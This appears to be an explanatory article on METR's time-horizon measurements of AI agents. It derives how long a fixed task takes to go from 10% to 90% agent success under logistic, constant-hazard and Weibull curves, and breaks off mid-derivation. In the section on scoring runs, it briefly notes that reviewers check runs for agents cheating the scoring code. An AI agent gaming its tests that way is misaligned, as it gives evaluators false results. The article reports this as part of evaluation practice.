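# How long a fixed long task takes to go from rare to routine success for AI agents

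## Task length, success curves and time horizons

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents finish short tasks more often than long ones, and the length of task they can finish has grown quickly from one generation of models to the next. Forecasters mostly use these facts to predict what length of task agents will manage by some future date. One can also hold the task fixed and ask when success will become routine. For example, if agents today finish a particular day-long programming task one time in ten, when will they finish it nine times in ten?

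How long a task takes to go from rare to routine success depends mainly on how sharply an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and on how fast the best agents are improving. Much of the evidence on both comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, which describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans.

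### How METR measures agents

METR gives every agent the same collection of tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. That time is the task's length, or human time. Most of the horizons METR published in the first half of 2026 are based on the Time Horizon 1.1 collection. According to METR's release announcement, it has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours.

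The tasks come from three sets, which METR (2026) counted in a March note on its statistical model. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take under a minute. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that experts work on for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues' examples include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation, which takes nine minutes. Other examples are writing a script that converts data from one format to another from examples alone, which takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours.

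METR measures human times by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks in the same environment as the agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where nobody has succeeded or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates the time. This happened for 21 of the 169 tasks in the original collection. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, so the length of a day-long task is usually an informed guess. However, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in human times affect the individual horizons far more than the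 speed of the trend.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own code repositories to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. The agents' success rates on these problems were in line with what the contractors' times would suggest, and lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. So a "day-long task" on METR's scale may take an hour or less for someone who knows the code well.

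Time horizons are based on how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the agent. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can often do what takes a person eight hours, but it may need only one hour or three. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent could run unattended. In METR's sense, a long task is a single piece of work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

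Each attempt by one agent at one task is a run. METR typically makes about eight runs per agent and task (six according to its results page), and code in the task environment automatically scores them. Every run counts as either a success or a failure. Many tasks are naturally pass/fail. For HCAST tasks with a graded score, the agent must reach the target that METR set for the human participants. On RE-Bench, it must match the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for attempts to cheat the scoring code, and correct the result if the agent cheated.

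The best agents have reached the limit of what the suite can measure. METR warns that Time Horizon 1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of evaluations in November 2026, with some tasks far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended.

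### From odds to a success curve

Percentages are an awkward scale for measuring improvement, because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Odds are easier to work with. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has odds of 4 to 1, or four successes for every failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success.

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 1.39. An agent that succeeds in two runs out of ten has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of −1.39, and a 50% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of zero. A rise from 50% to 80% is as large on this scale as a rise from 80% to 94%, because each multiplies the odds by four.

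METR assumes that an agent's log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Let t be the length of the task, h a length that marks how capable the agent is, and β (beta) the slope, which sets how steeply success falls. Then

log-odds = β × ln(h / t),

which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the logistic success curve. It is close to 100% for tasks much shorter than h, close to zero for tasks much longer than h, and falls in a stretched S shape in between. When t equals h, h/t is 1 and p is exactly 50% whatever the slope, so h is the agent's 50% horizon. Success of 80% requires odds of 4, so (h/t)^β must equal 4, and the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

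METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less, because passing five versions of one puzzle is weaker evidence than passing five unrelated tasks. The procedure borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, but takes one large shortcut. Exam designers estimate how hard each question is from people's answers, whereas METR uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty and does not check this against the agents' results.

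Overall, the relationship between AI success rates and the logarithm of human time is roughly linear. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the average success rate of their models on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The straight line is still a modelling choice, and others have fitted different shapes. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

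### How steep the curve is

A typical slope is roughly 0.6, the average for METR's original suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine outside benchmarks and used this average for those that publish only an overall score, since a slope can't be calculated from that alone.

This number invites a mistake, because METR has written slopes in two different units. In the post on domains, a slope of 0.25 means that the odds change by a factor of 1.28 when the task length doubles. Since ln(1.28) is about 0.25, the slope there is the change in log-odds per doubling of length. The β in the formula above is an exponent, and it works with natural logarithms. One doubling is 0.693 on the natural scale, so the conversion is a division:

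β = 0.6 / 0.693 ≈ 0.87.

The 80% horizons support this reading. Kwa and colleagues found them to be 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. An exponent of 0.87 gives a ratio of 5.0 (computed), in the middle of that range, while an exponent of 0.6 would give about 10. A typical agent on the original suite therefore had a β of about 0.87, and its odds of success fell by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubled in length.

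For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, this slope gives the following success rates, all of them computed from the formula:

| Task length (human time) | Doublings away from the horizon | Log-odds | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.6 shorter | +2.15 | 8.6 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 hours | 3.6 longer | −2.15 | 1 to 8.6 | 10% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer. This agent has a one-hour horizon, but it still fails one five-minute task in ten and completes one twelve-hour task in ten. The time a task takes a human therefore grows by a factor of 144 as the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 10%. Even if it is given only tasks of under an hour, the agent will fail quite often.

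The 50% horizon of the best agents has grown exponentially since 2019. In its Time Horizon 1.1 figures, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, though other periods and task sets give doubling times from about three to seven months. Only the ratio of h to t matters in the formula, so if the slope stays the same, doubling the horizon improves the odds of success on a fixed task as much as halving the task's length would. Each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds.

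### Why 10% and 90%

The thresholds of 10% for "rare" and 90% for "routine" are conventions, and nothing about an agent changes abruptly at either one. Their main merit is that they are round numbers equally far from an even chance, at log-odds of −2.20 and +2.20, which are 4.39 apart. Using 20% and 80% instead reduces the distance to 2.77 and so gives a shorter estimate of how long the change takes.

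Thomas Kwa, in a later clarification for METR, noted that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or higher, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The distance from 10% to 99% is 6.8 in log-odds, more than 1.5 times the distance from 10% to 90% (computed). Kwa gives two practical reasons why METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of length, more than the entire suite has now. Also, far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

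The 90% level is less demanding, but like every point away from the middle of the curve, it depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. METR fits two numbers per agent, which determine the whole curve. As Kwa pointed out, the 20% and 80% horizons are therefore not independent measurements. An agent that gets better at the hard tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon simply because the fitted curve has become shallower. The 10% and 90% points are even further from the middle, so an estimate of the time between them depends more on the assumed shape than any 50% horizon does.

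## From a curve and a trend to a number of months

An agent with a typical slope finishes nine in ten tasks of one length and one in ten tasks about 150 times as long. As agents improve, a fixed task moves from the hard end of the best agents' success curve, where they finish it one time in ten, to the easy end, where they finish it nine times in ten. For this to happen, the horizon has to grow by the same factor of about 150. The transition time is how long the trend takes to produce that growth.

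### The derivation

Let h₁ be the 50% horizon of the best agents when they succeed on the task 10% of the time, and h₂ their horizon when they succeed 90% of the time. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9 and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the formula for the success curve gives

β × ln(h₁ / t) = −ln 9

β × ln(h₂ / t) = +ln 9.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the task length t:

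β × ln(h₂ / h₁) = 2 ln 9 = ln 81 ≈ 4.39.

The horizon must therefore grow by a factor of 81^(1/β). Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns this factor into a number of doublings, N:

N = log₂(81) / β = 6.34 / β.

If the horizon doubles every D months, then

transition time = N × D.

At a slope of 0.87, N is about 7.3, so the horizon has to grow about 160-fold. (The rounded lengths for a one-hour horizon, 5 minutes and 12 hours, gave 144-fold.) If the horizon doubles every four months, slightly faster than the 131 days METR measured for models released since 2023, the transition takes about 29 months (7.3 × 4). The estimate is proportional to D and inversely proportional to β, so it would double if the trend were half as fast or the slope half as steep.

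The monthly rise in log-odds gives the same number. Each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, so with a doubling every four months they rise by 0.15 a month, and the 4.39 rise from 10% to 90% takes 29 months. The success rate itself rises unevenly, by about 1.4 percentage points a month near 10%, almost 4 near 50%, and 1.4 again near 90%. Going from 10% to 20% takes more than five months, from 20% to 80% about 18, and from 80% to 90% another five (all computed). Someone who tracked only this task might think that the agents had suddenly improved and then stalled, even though their horizon had been doubling on schedule throughout.

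### A shortcut from published horizons

METR usually reports a model's 50% and 80% horizons and not its slope, but the slope follows from the ratio of the two. The 50% horizon is longer by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 2/β doublings. Since N is 6.34/β,

N = 3.17 × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

The 3.17 is simply the distance from 10% to 90% in log-odds divided by the distance from 50% to 80%.

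The published pairs in the first two rows below come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that relayed METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. The third row is for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 80% horizon is inferred from METR's March 2026 note, which gives a noise-adjusted value of 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% above the unadjusted value. The last three columns are computed.

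| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months, if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 | 7.0 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 7.8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.59 | 10.7 | 43 |

The first two pairs come from METR's original task suite and predate a correction to its fitting procedure. Until March 3, 2026, the procedure included a penalty on steep slopes that METR had not intended to have any real effect. According to METR, the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered all 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, by as much as 20% for recent ones. Ratios from before that date are therefore somewhat too large, so the shortcut slightly overestimates the number of doublings.

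The Opus 4.6 figures already include the correction, so the penalty can't explain why that model's curve is so much flatter. If the flatness is real and later models share it, the estimate grows by more than a year.

### A one-hour task from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

For example, METR's horizons imply that a task that takes a person one hour has already gone most of the way from rare to routine success. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Dividing that by 60 minutes gives 0.058, and raising the result to the power 0.87 gives odds of 0.084, or about 1 to 12. GPT-4 should therefore finish a one-hour task about 8% of the time. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, which is 12.0 times the length of the task. Raising 12.0 to the same power gives odds of 8.7 to 1, or a success rate of about 90%.

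The two releases are about 35 months apart. In that time the horizon grew 205-fold, or 7.7 doublings of about four and a half months each. GPT-4 was a little below the 10% mark, so going from exactly 10% to exactly 90% would take slightly less time, about 33 months (computed).

All of these success rates come from fitted curves, not from counts of successes on one-hour tasks. The example applies the formula to real dates, but it can't confirm the curve the formula assumes or show how agents actually performed on such tasks.

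Both ends of the example are also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, which gives a success rate of 4% to 13% on the one-hour task (computed). The 3.5-minute estimate also predates the March 2026 correction. The corrected value is probably a little higher, because the old penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models. On the original task suite, METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, which would mean 11%.

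The later end matters more. With its own fitted slope of 0.59, Opus 4.6 should finish the one-hour task only about 81% of the time, and an agent with that slope would need a horizon of about 40 hours to reach 90%. The 90% figure combines a horizon from one curve with a slope from another, which is not quite valid because flatter fits tend to come with longer horizons. METR has also fitted all its models with a single common slope. The noise-adjusted results in its March 2026 note imply that this slope is about 0.84, close to the typical value on the original suite. With the common slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to about 8 hours 20 minutes, and its computed success rate on the one-hour task is about 86%.

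To be consistent, the example would use the common slope at both ends. Nguyen and Fithian, whose reanalysis of METR's data also uses a common slope as its baseline, put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. The success rate on the one-hour task then rises from 9% to 86% in 35 months. The horizon doubles about every five months, and the full transition takes about 38 months instead of 33 (computed). This difference of about one doubling time comes entirely from how the same agents' results are fitted.

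### Does the slope stay the same?

The estimate assumes that the success curve is logistic all the way out to 10% and 90%. The curve would have a different shape under constant hazard, for example, where an agent is equally likely to fail fatally in every human-minute of a task. The estimate also assumes that the task is about as hard for agents as other tasks of its length, and that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace for more than two years. The derivation depends most on a further assumption, that successive models have the same slope β, so the whole success curve shifts towards longer tasks without becoming steeper or flatter. Subtracting the two equations gives a simple answer only because β is the same in both.

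If the curve slides like this, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant, and both horizons double at the same speed. Kwa and colleagues found that, for models released from 2019 to 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Over six years, that three-day difference would narrow the ratio by only about a tenth (computed), so there is no sign of a steady drift in the slope over that period. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend but hasn't measured them.

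This is decent evidence, but it is weaker than the close match suggests. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve for each model, so they could not have moved entirely independently. Even with a shared trend, slopes can vary from one model to the next. Kwa and colleagues' range of 4 to 6 for the ratio corresponds to 6.3 to 8.2 doublings, or 25 to 33 months at a four-month doubling time (computed). The data also end in spring 2025, well before Opus 4.6.

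A more direct test is to see which assumption predicts better. For each model in its March note, METR left out the results on one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results, then repeated this for every family. Of about a dozen ways of fitting the data, the common slope had the lowest error on both measures METR used. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the further it moved them, the better the predictions became. In a separate check, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each from the other four and found much the same. The common slope beat individual slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

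Better prediction suggests that with 228 tasks, most of the variation in fitted slopes is noise, which favours the common slope over Opus 4.6's flat curve, though it doesn't prove that every model has the same slope. METR also found a reason to distrust the flat curve. The logistic formula gives failures on very easy tasks a probability near zero, so when a strong model does fail a few, the fit flattens the whole curve. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. These horizons imply a slope of at least about 0.9 (computed), so much of the flatness comes from occasional failures on short tasks. Those failures were real, though, and would matter to a user who needs reliability on short tasks.

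If slopes do change, the formula needs one for each end of the transition. With β₁ for the agents that succeed 10% of the time and β₂ for those that succeed 90% of the time,

N = 3.17 × (1/β₁ + 1/β₂).

With a starting slope of 0.87 and a four-month doubling time, the calculated transition time is 29 months if the slope stays the same. If the slope has flattened to 0.59 by the end, the calculated time rises to 36 months, or 9.0 doublings. If it has steepened to 1.2, the calculated time falls to 25 months, or 6.3 doublings. The later agents' slope matters because the hard part of reaching routine success is eliminating failures on tasks well inside the horizon, and a flat curve means that many of those failures remain.

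A flatter slope can even cancel out the gain from a longer horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 finishes a one-hour task 80% of the time. A successor with a slope of 0.59 would need a horizon of nearly 11 hours to match it (computed). The horizon on METR's chart would have more than doubled, but the success rate on the one-hour task would still be 80%. On tasks much longer than the horizon, the flatter curve would raise the success rate, and progress would look faster than the trend.

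Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection, which concerns how human time is converted into difficulty more than the slope. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve, the same for every model, instead of a straight line against the logarithm of human time. The curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A formula that counts doublings therefore looks unreliable, because some doublings require more improvement than others.

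Counting doublings of METR's horizon is still a reasonable way to estimate the transition time, though it is less reliable for saying which task length agents have reached. In this kind of model, the log-odds of success depend on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. A fixed task has constant difficulty, so ability still has to raise the log-odds by 4.39, however difficulty varies with length. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, almost coincide with the horizons METR gets from a straight line. METR's horizons therefore seem to track ability well, even where they are misleading as a number of minutes.

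### Why length changes the date but not the duration

The log-odds that an agent succeeds at a task are β × ln h minus β × ln t. The second term is fixed for a given task and sets how far the task starts from 50%. As agents improve, every task's log-odds rise by the same amount each month. A week-long task and a 15-minute task therefore need the same number of doublings of h to go from rare to routine success, though those doublings happen at different times.

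For a slope of 0.87 and a four-month doubling time, the dates compare as follows (all computed):

| Task length (human time) | 50% horizon when success is 10% | 50% horizon when success is 90% | Transition time | Start and finish, compared with a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 3.1 hours | 29 months | 8 months earlier |
| 1 hour | 4.8 minutes | 12.5 hours | 29 months | – |
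| 8 hours | 38 minutes | 100 hours | 29 months | 12 months later |
| 40 hours | 3.2 hours | 500 hours | 29 months | 21 months later |

The estimates in the rows for longer tasks extrapolate far beyond the evidence. An eight-hour task becomes routine only when the 50% horizon is about 100 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian plot essentially this picture from METR's data, showing each model's predicted success rate on a log-odds scale against its release date, for seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. With a common slope and straight-line difficulty, the seven curves have the same shape and are spaced according to the difference in length. With the flexible curve, the spacing is uneven, and the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide. The simple formula would put these two transitions about 7.6 months apart at a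 four-month doubling time (computed), but in this fit they happen at almost the same time. The flat stretch in difficulty therefore mostly affects *when* a short task becomes routine.

The same cancellation keeps some large measurement errors from affecting the transition time. If METR has overstated a task's length by a factor of two, the task reaches both 10% and 90% one doubling earlier, and the time between them is unchanged. The 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' repository experiment would shift both dates by about 9 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time (computed). A task suite that is too easy or too hard for AI agents has a similar effect, because it raises or lowers all models' horizons together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the speed of their trend than in any single model's horizon.

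An error in the doubling time changes the transition time, but an error that scales all horizons equally does not. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all the horizons would delay it by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years. For a fixed task, halving the horizons would leave the transition time at 29 months, while doubling the doubling time would increase it to 58 months.

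Task length affects how long the transition takes if the slope of the success curve changes gradually over the years, because longer tasks make the transition later, with later models. If future curves are flatter than today's, a 40-hour task will start the transition later than a one-hour task and also take longer to go from rare to routine success.

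## The shape of the success curve

The count of 7.3 doublings depends on the logistic curve, which METR uses because it fits the results reasonably well. Other researchers have instead started from a theory of why agents fail at long tasks, in which an agent works step by step and at any step may make a mistake it never recovers from. Curves built on this theory differ from the logistic one mainly near 10% and 90% success, where a transition starts and finishes. The simplest of them shortens the estimate from 29 months to 18.

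### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has the same chance of getting each one right, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. Its chance of finishing is

success rate = (success rate per step)^n.

An agent has to get 97.7% of steps right to finish a 100-step task one time in ten, and 99.9% right to finish it nine times in ten (both computed). On a test of single steps, this would look like a gain of about two percentage points by a model that was already close to perfect. The error rate is a better measure of the improvement because it falls 22-fold, from one mistake in 44 steps to one in about 950.

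As with the logistic curve, the transition comes later for a longer task but requires about the same proportional improvement. The error rate has to fall from 21% to 1% for a 10-step task, a 20-fold cut, and from 0.23% to 0.011% for a 1,000-step task, a 22-fold cut (computed).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the horizon, the longest task an agent can finish with a given success rate s. The horizon is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. When mistakes are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relationship to explain why horizons grow exponentially. Error rates typically fall as a power law in training compute, and compute has grown exponentially, so error rates have fallen exponentially and horizons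 have grown exponentially. Cutting the error rate 22-fold therefore lengthens the horizon 22-fold, or by 4.45 doublings.

The error rate in the formula counts only mistakes that the agent never repairs. Agents run tests, notice faults and go back to fix them, so this rate is the rate of all mistakes multiplied by the share left uncorrected. An agent could achieve the 22-fold cut by reducing its rate of mistakes and the share it leaves uncorrected by a factor of 4.7 each (computed).

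### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in roughly this way on METR's tasks. He avoided having to say what counts as a step by using human time instead. Under constant hazard, an agent fails the way a radioactive atom decays, with the same risk in every human-minute. The success rate is then

p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

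Success reaches 10% when the horizon is 0.30 times the length of the task, and 90% when it is 6.6 times the length. Between those points the horizon has to grow 22-fold, which is 4.45 doublings (N) and takes about 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months (computed). Each doubling changes the success rate to its square root, so a rate of 10% rises to 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and then 93%.

Under constant hazard, going from 10% to 50% success takes 1.7 doublings, or 7 months, and going from 50% to 90% takes 2.7 doublings, or 11 months. Under the logistic curve, the two stages take equally long. If constant hazard is right, someone who extrapolates from the first stage will expect routine success too early.

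Ord also estimated the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the horizons for higher success rates reaching it, assuming a doubling time of seven months. The last two columns below are computed from his formula.

| Success rate | Ord's stated lag behind 50% | Lag from the formula, 7-month doubling | Lag from the formula, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 year | 11 months | 7 months |
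| 90% | about 2 years | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 4 years | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | about 6 years | 66 months | 38 months |

His figures match the formula's results when those are rounded to whole years. Rounding has the largest effect at the 90% threshold, where it raises the lag from 19 months to 24.

The evidence for constant hazard was modest. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two, and he called for a proper statistical comparison. He also checked the prediction that, under constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was 0.25 times (15 minutes against 59), which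 Ord considered close enough given the noise.

That is fair for a single model. However, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts a ratio of 3.1. If noise alone explained the difference, some models should have had ratios below 3.1.

### When the risk of failure falls

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a January blog post, using a curve that lets the risk change. The Weibull curve is a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last. It adds a shape parameter κ (kappa) to the constant-hazard formula:

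p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

If κ is 1, the hazard, or risk of failure at each moment, is constant. If κ is above 1, the risk rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the risk falls, as a newborn's risk of death does in the period after birth. The number of doublings is 4.45/κ, so a smaller κ means a flatter curve and a longer transition.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Going from rare to routine success therefore takes 7.4 doublings at a κ of 0.6 and 4.9 at 0.9, or 30 and 20 months if each doubling takes four months (computed). At a κ of 0.6, the risk of failure in the hundredth minute is about a tenth of the risk in the first. At that κ, doubling the length of a task that the agent finishes half the time lowers its success rate to 35%, compared with 25% if the risk were constant throughout.

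This persuaded Ord to give up constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he explained that he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical κ at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range. The published horizons also suggest a κ below 1, because Weibull curves would need a κ between 0.63 and 0.82 to produce the 4-to-6-fold ratios that Kwa and colleagues found (computed).

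The people METR timed depart further from constant hazard than the agents do. In his 2025 paper, Ord estimated from METR's chart that about half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. He wrote that constant hazard predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but his rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success gives 0.4% (computed), which makes the gap wider. Hamilton's κ for humans is 0.37, which predicts 22%. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep a higher rate of random failure throughout. The fits can't confirm this, because averaging over easy and hard tasks of the same length would produce the same pattern even if the risk never changed within a task.

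Dividing 4.45 by a single κ gives the transition time only if κ stays the same from one model to the next, just as the logistic formula requires a constant β. Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size. Stronger models had a lower risk of failure overall, but the risk did not fall any faster as a task went on. This gives some support to a stable shape, though Hamilton warns that the data are limited, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

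The estimates for individual models are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one, so Ord expected its κ to be low, like a human's. But its fitted κ was similar to other models', and he could not explain why.

The three shapes give the following success rates for an agent with a one-hour horizon (all computed):

| Task length (human time) | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.87 |
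|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 5% | 10% |

On long tasks, the constant-hazard curve clearly differs from the Weibull and logistic curves. Those two stay within about five percentage points of each other throughout, and they take almost the same number of doublings to go from 10% to 90% success (7.4 for the Weibull and 7.3 for the logistic). But with a four-month doubling time, the Weibull curve takes 12 months to go from 10% to 50% and 18 more to reach 90%, while the logistic curve takes about 15 months for each step.

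### Steps that depend on earlier steps

In real tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that misreads the instructions at the start will probably get everything after that wrong, and one that has set up its tools correctly has an easier time later. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, accounted for this by giving each step a probability of success conditional on the agent having done well enough on the steps before it. The success rate for the task is the product of these probabilities.

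Products are awkward to model, so Ududec rewrote this one as a sum. The surprisal of a step is minus the logarithm of its probability of success. It is zero for a step the agent is certain to get right and 0.69 for one it gets right half the time. The success rate is then

p = e^(−sum of the surprisals).

If every step has the same surprisal, total surprisal grows in proportion to the number of steps, which again gives a constant hazard. Ududec assumed instead that it grows as some power α (alpha) of the number of steps, plus noise. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, the result is a Weibull curve with α in place of κ, and the transition takes 4.45/α doublings. Any process in which total surprisal grows as a power of length produces this shape, so a Weibull curve doesn't require agents to become more reliable as a task goes on.

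Ududec also examined the errors in METR's logistic curves and found that groups of models did better or worse than their curves on the same tasks. His own model removed this pattern, but it also allowed for differences between tasks, which may have helped as much as the power law did. Groups of tasks still had correlated errors, so something other than length makes certain tasks easy or hard together, and neither the logistic fit nor Ududec's accounts for it.

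Dependence between steps can also lower the accuracy of each step as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs almost no thought. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had lost the correct total in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point (computed), so accuracy must have fallen after the first step.

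To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so conversation length was part of the problem. Very large models had nearly perfect accuracy when the history was correct. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it.

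If earlier errors make later ones more likely, the risk of failure rises during a task, which corresponds to a κ above 1 and a faster transition. With a κ of 1.5, for example, the transition would take 3.0 doublings, or 12 months (computed). This seems unlikely for current agents. Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong, and the leading agents now reason this way. Models also get no credit for correcting themselves in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues do report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, but if it dominated on METR's tasks, Hamilton should have found values of κ above 1 rather than below it.

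In the same study, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would make one about every 9,800 steps and Claude one about every 1,900 (computed). A difference of 0.04 percentage points in per-step accuracy would therefore let GPT-5 handle a task five times as long.

### A task as an opponent

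The logistic curve can also have a theory behind it. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post responding to the constant-hazard model, borrows from the ratings used in competitive games. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If an agent of strength h^β plays against a task of strength t^β, its chance of winning is

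p = h^β / (h^β + t^β),

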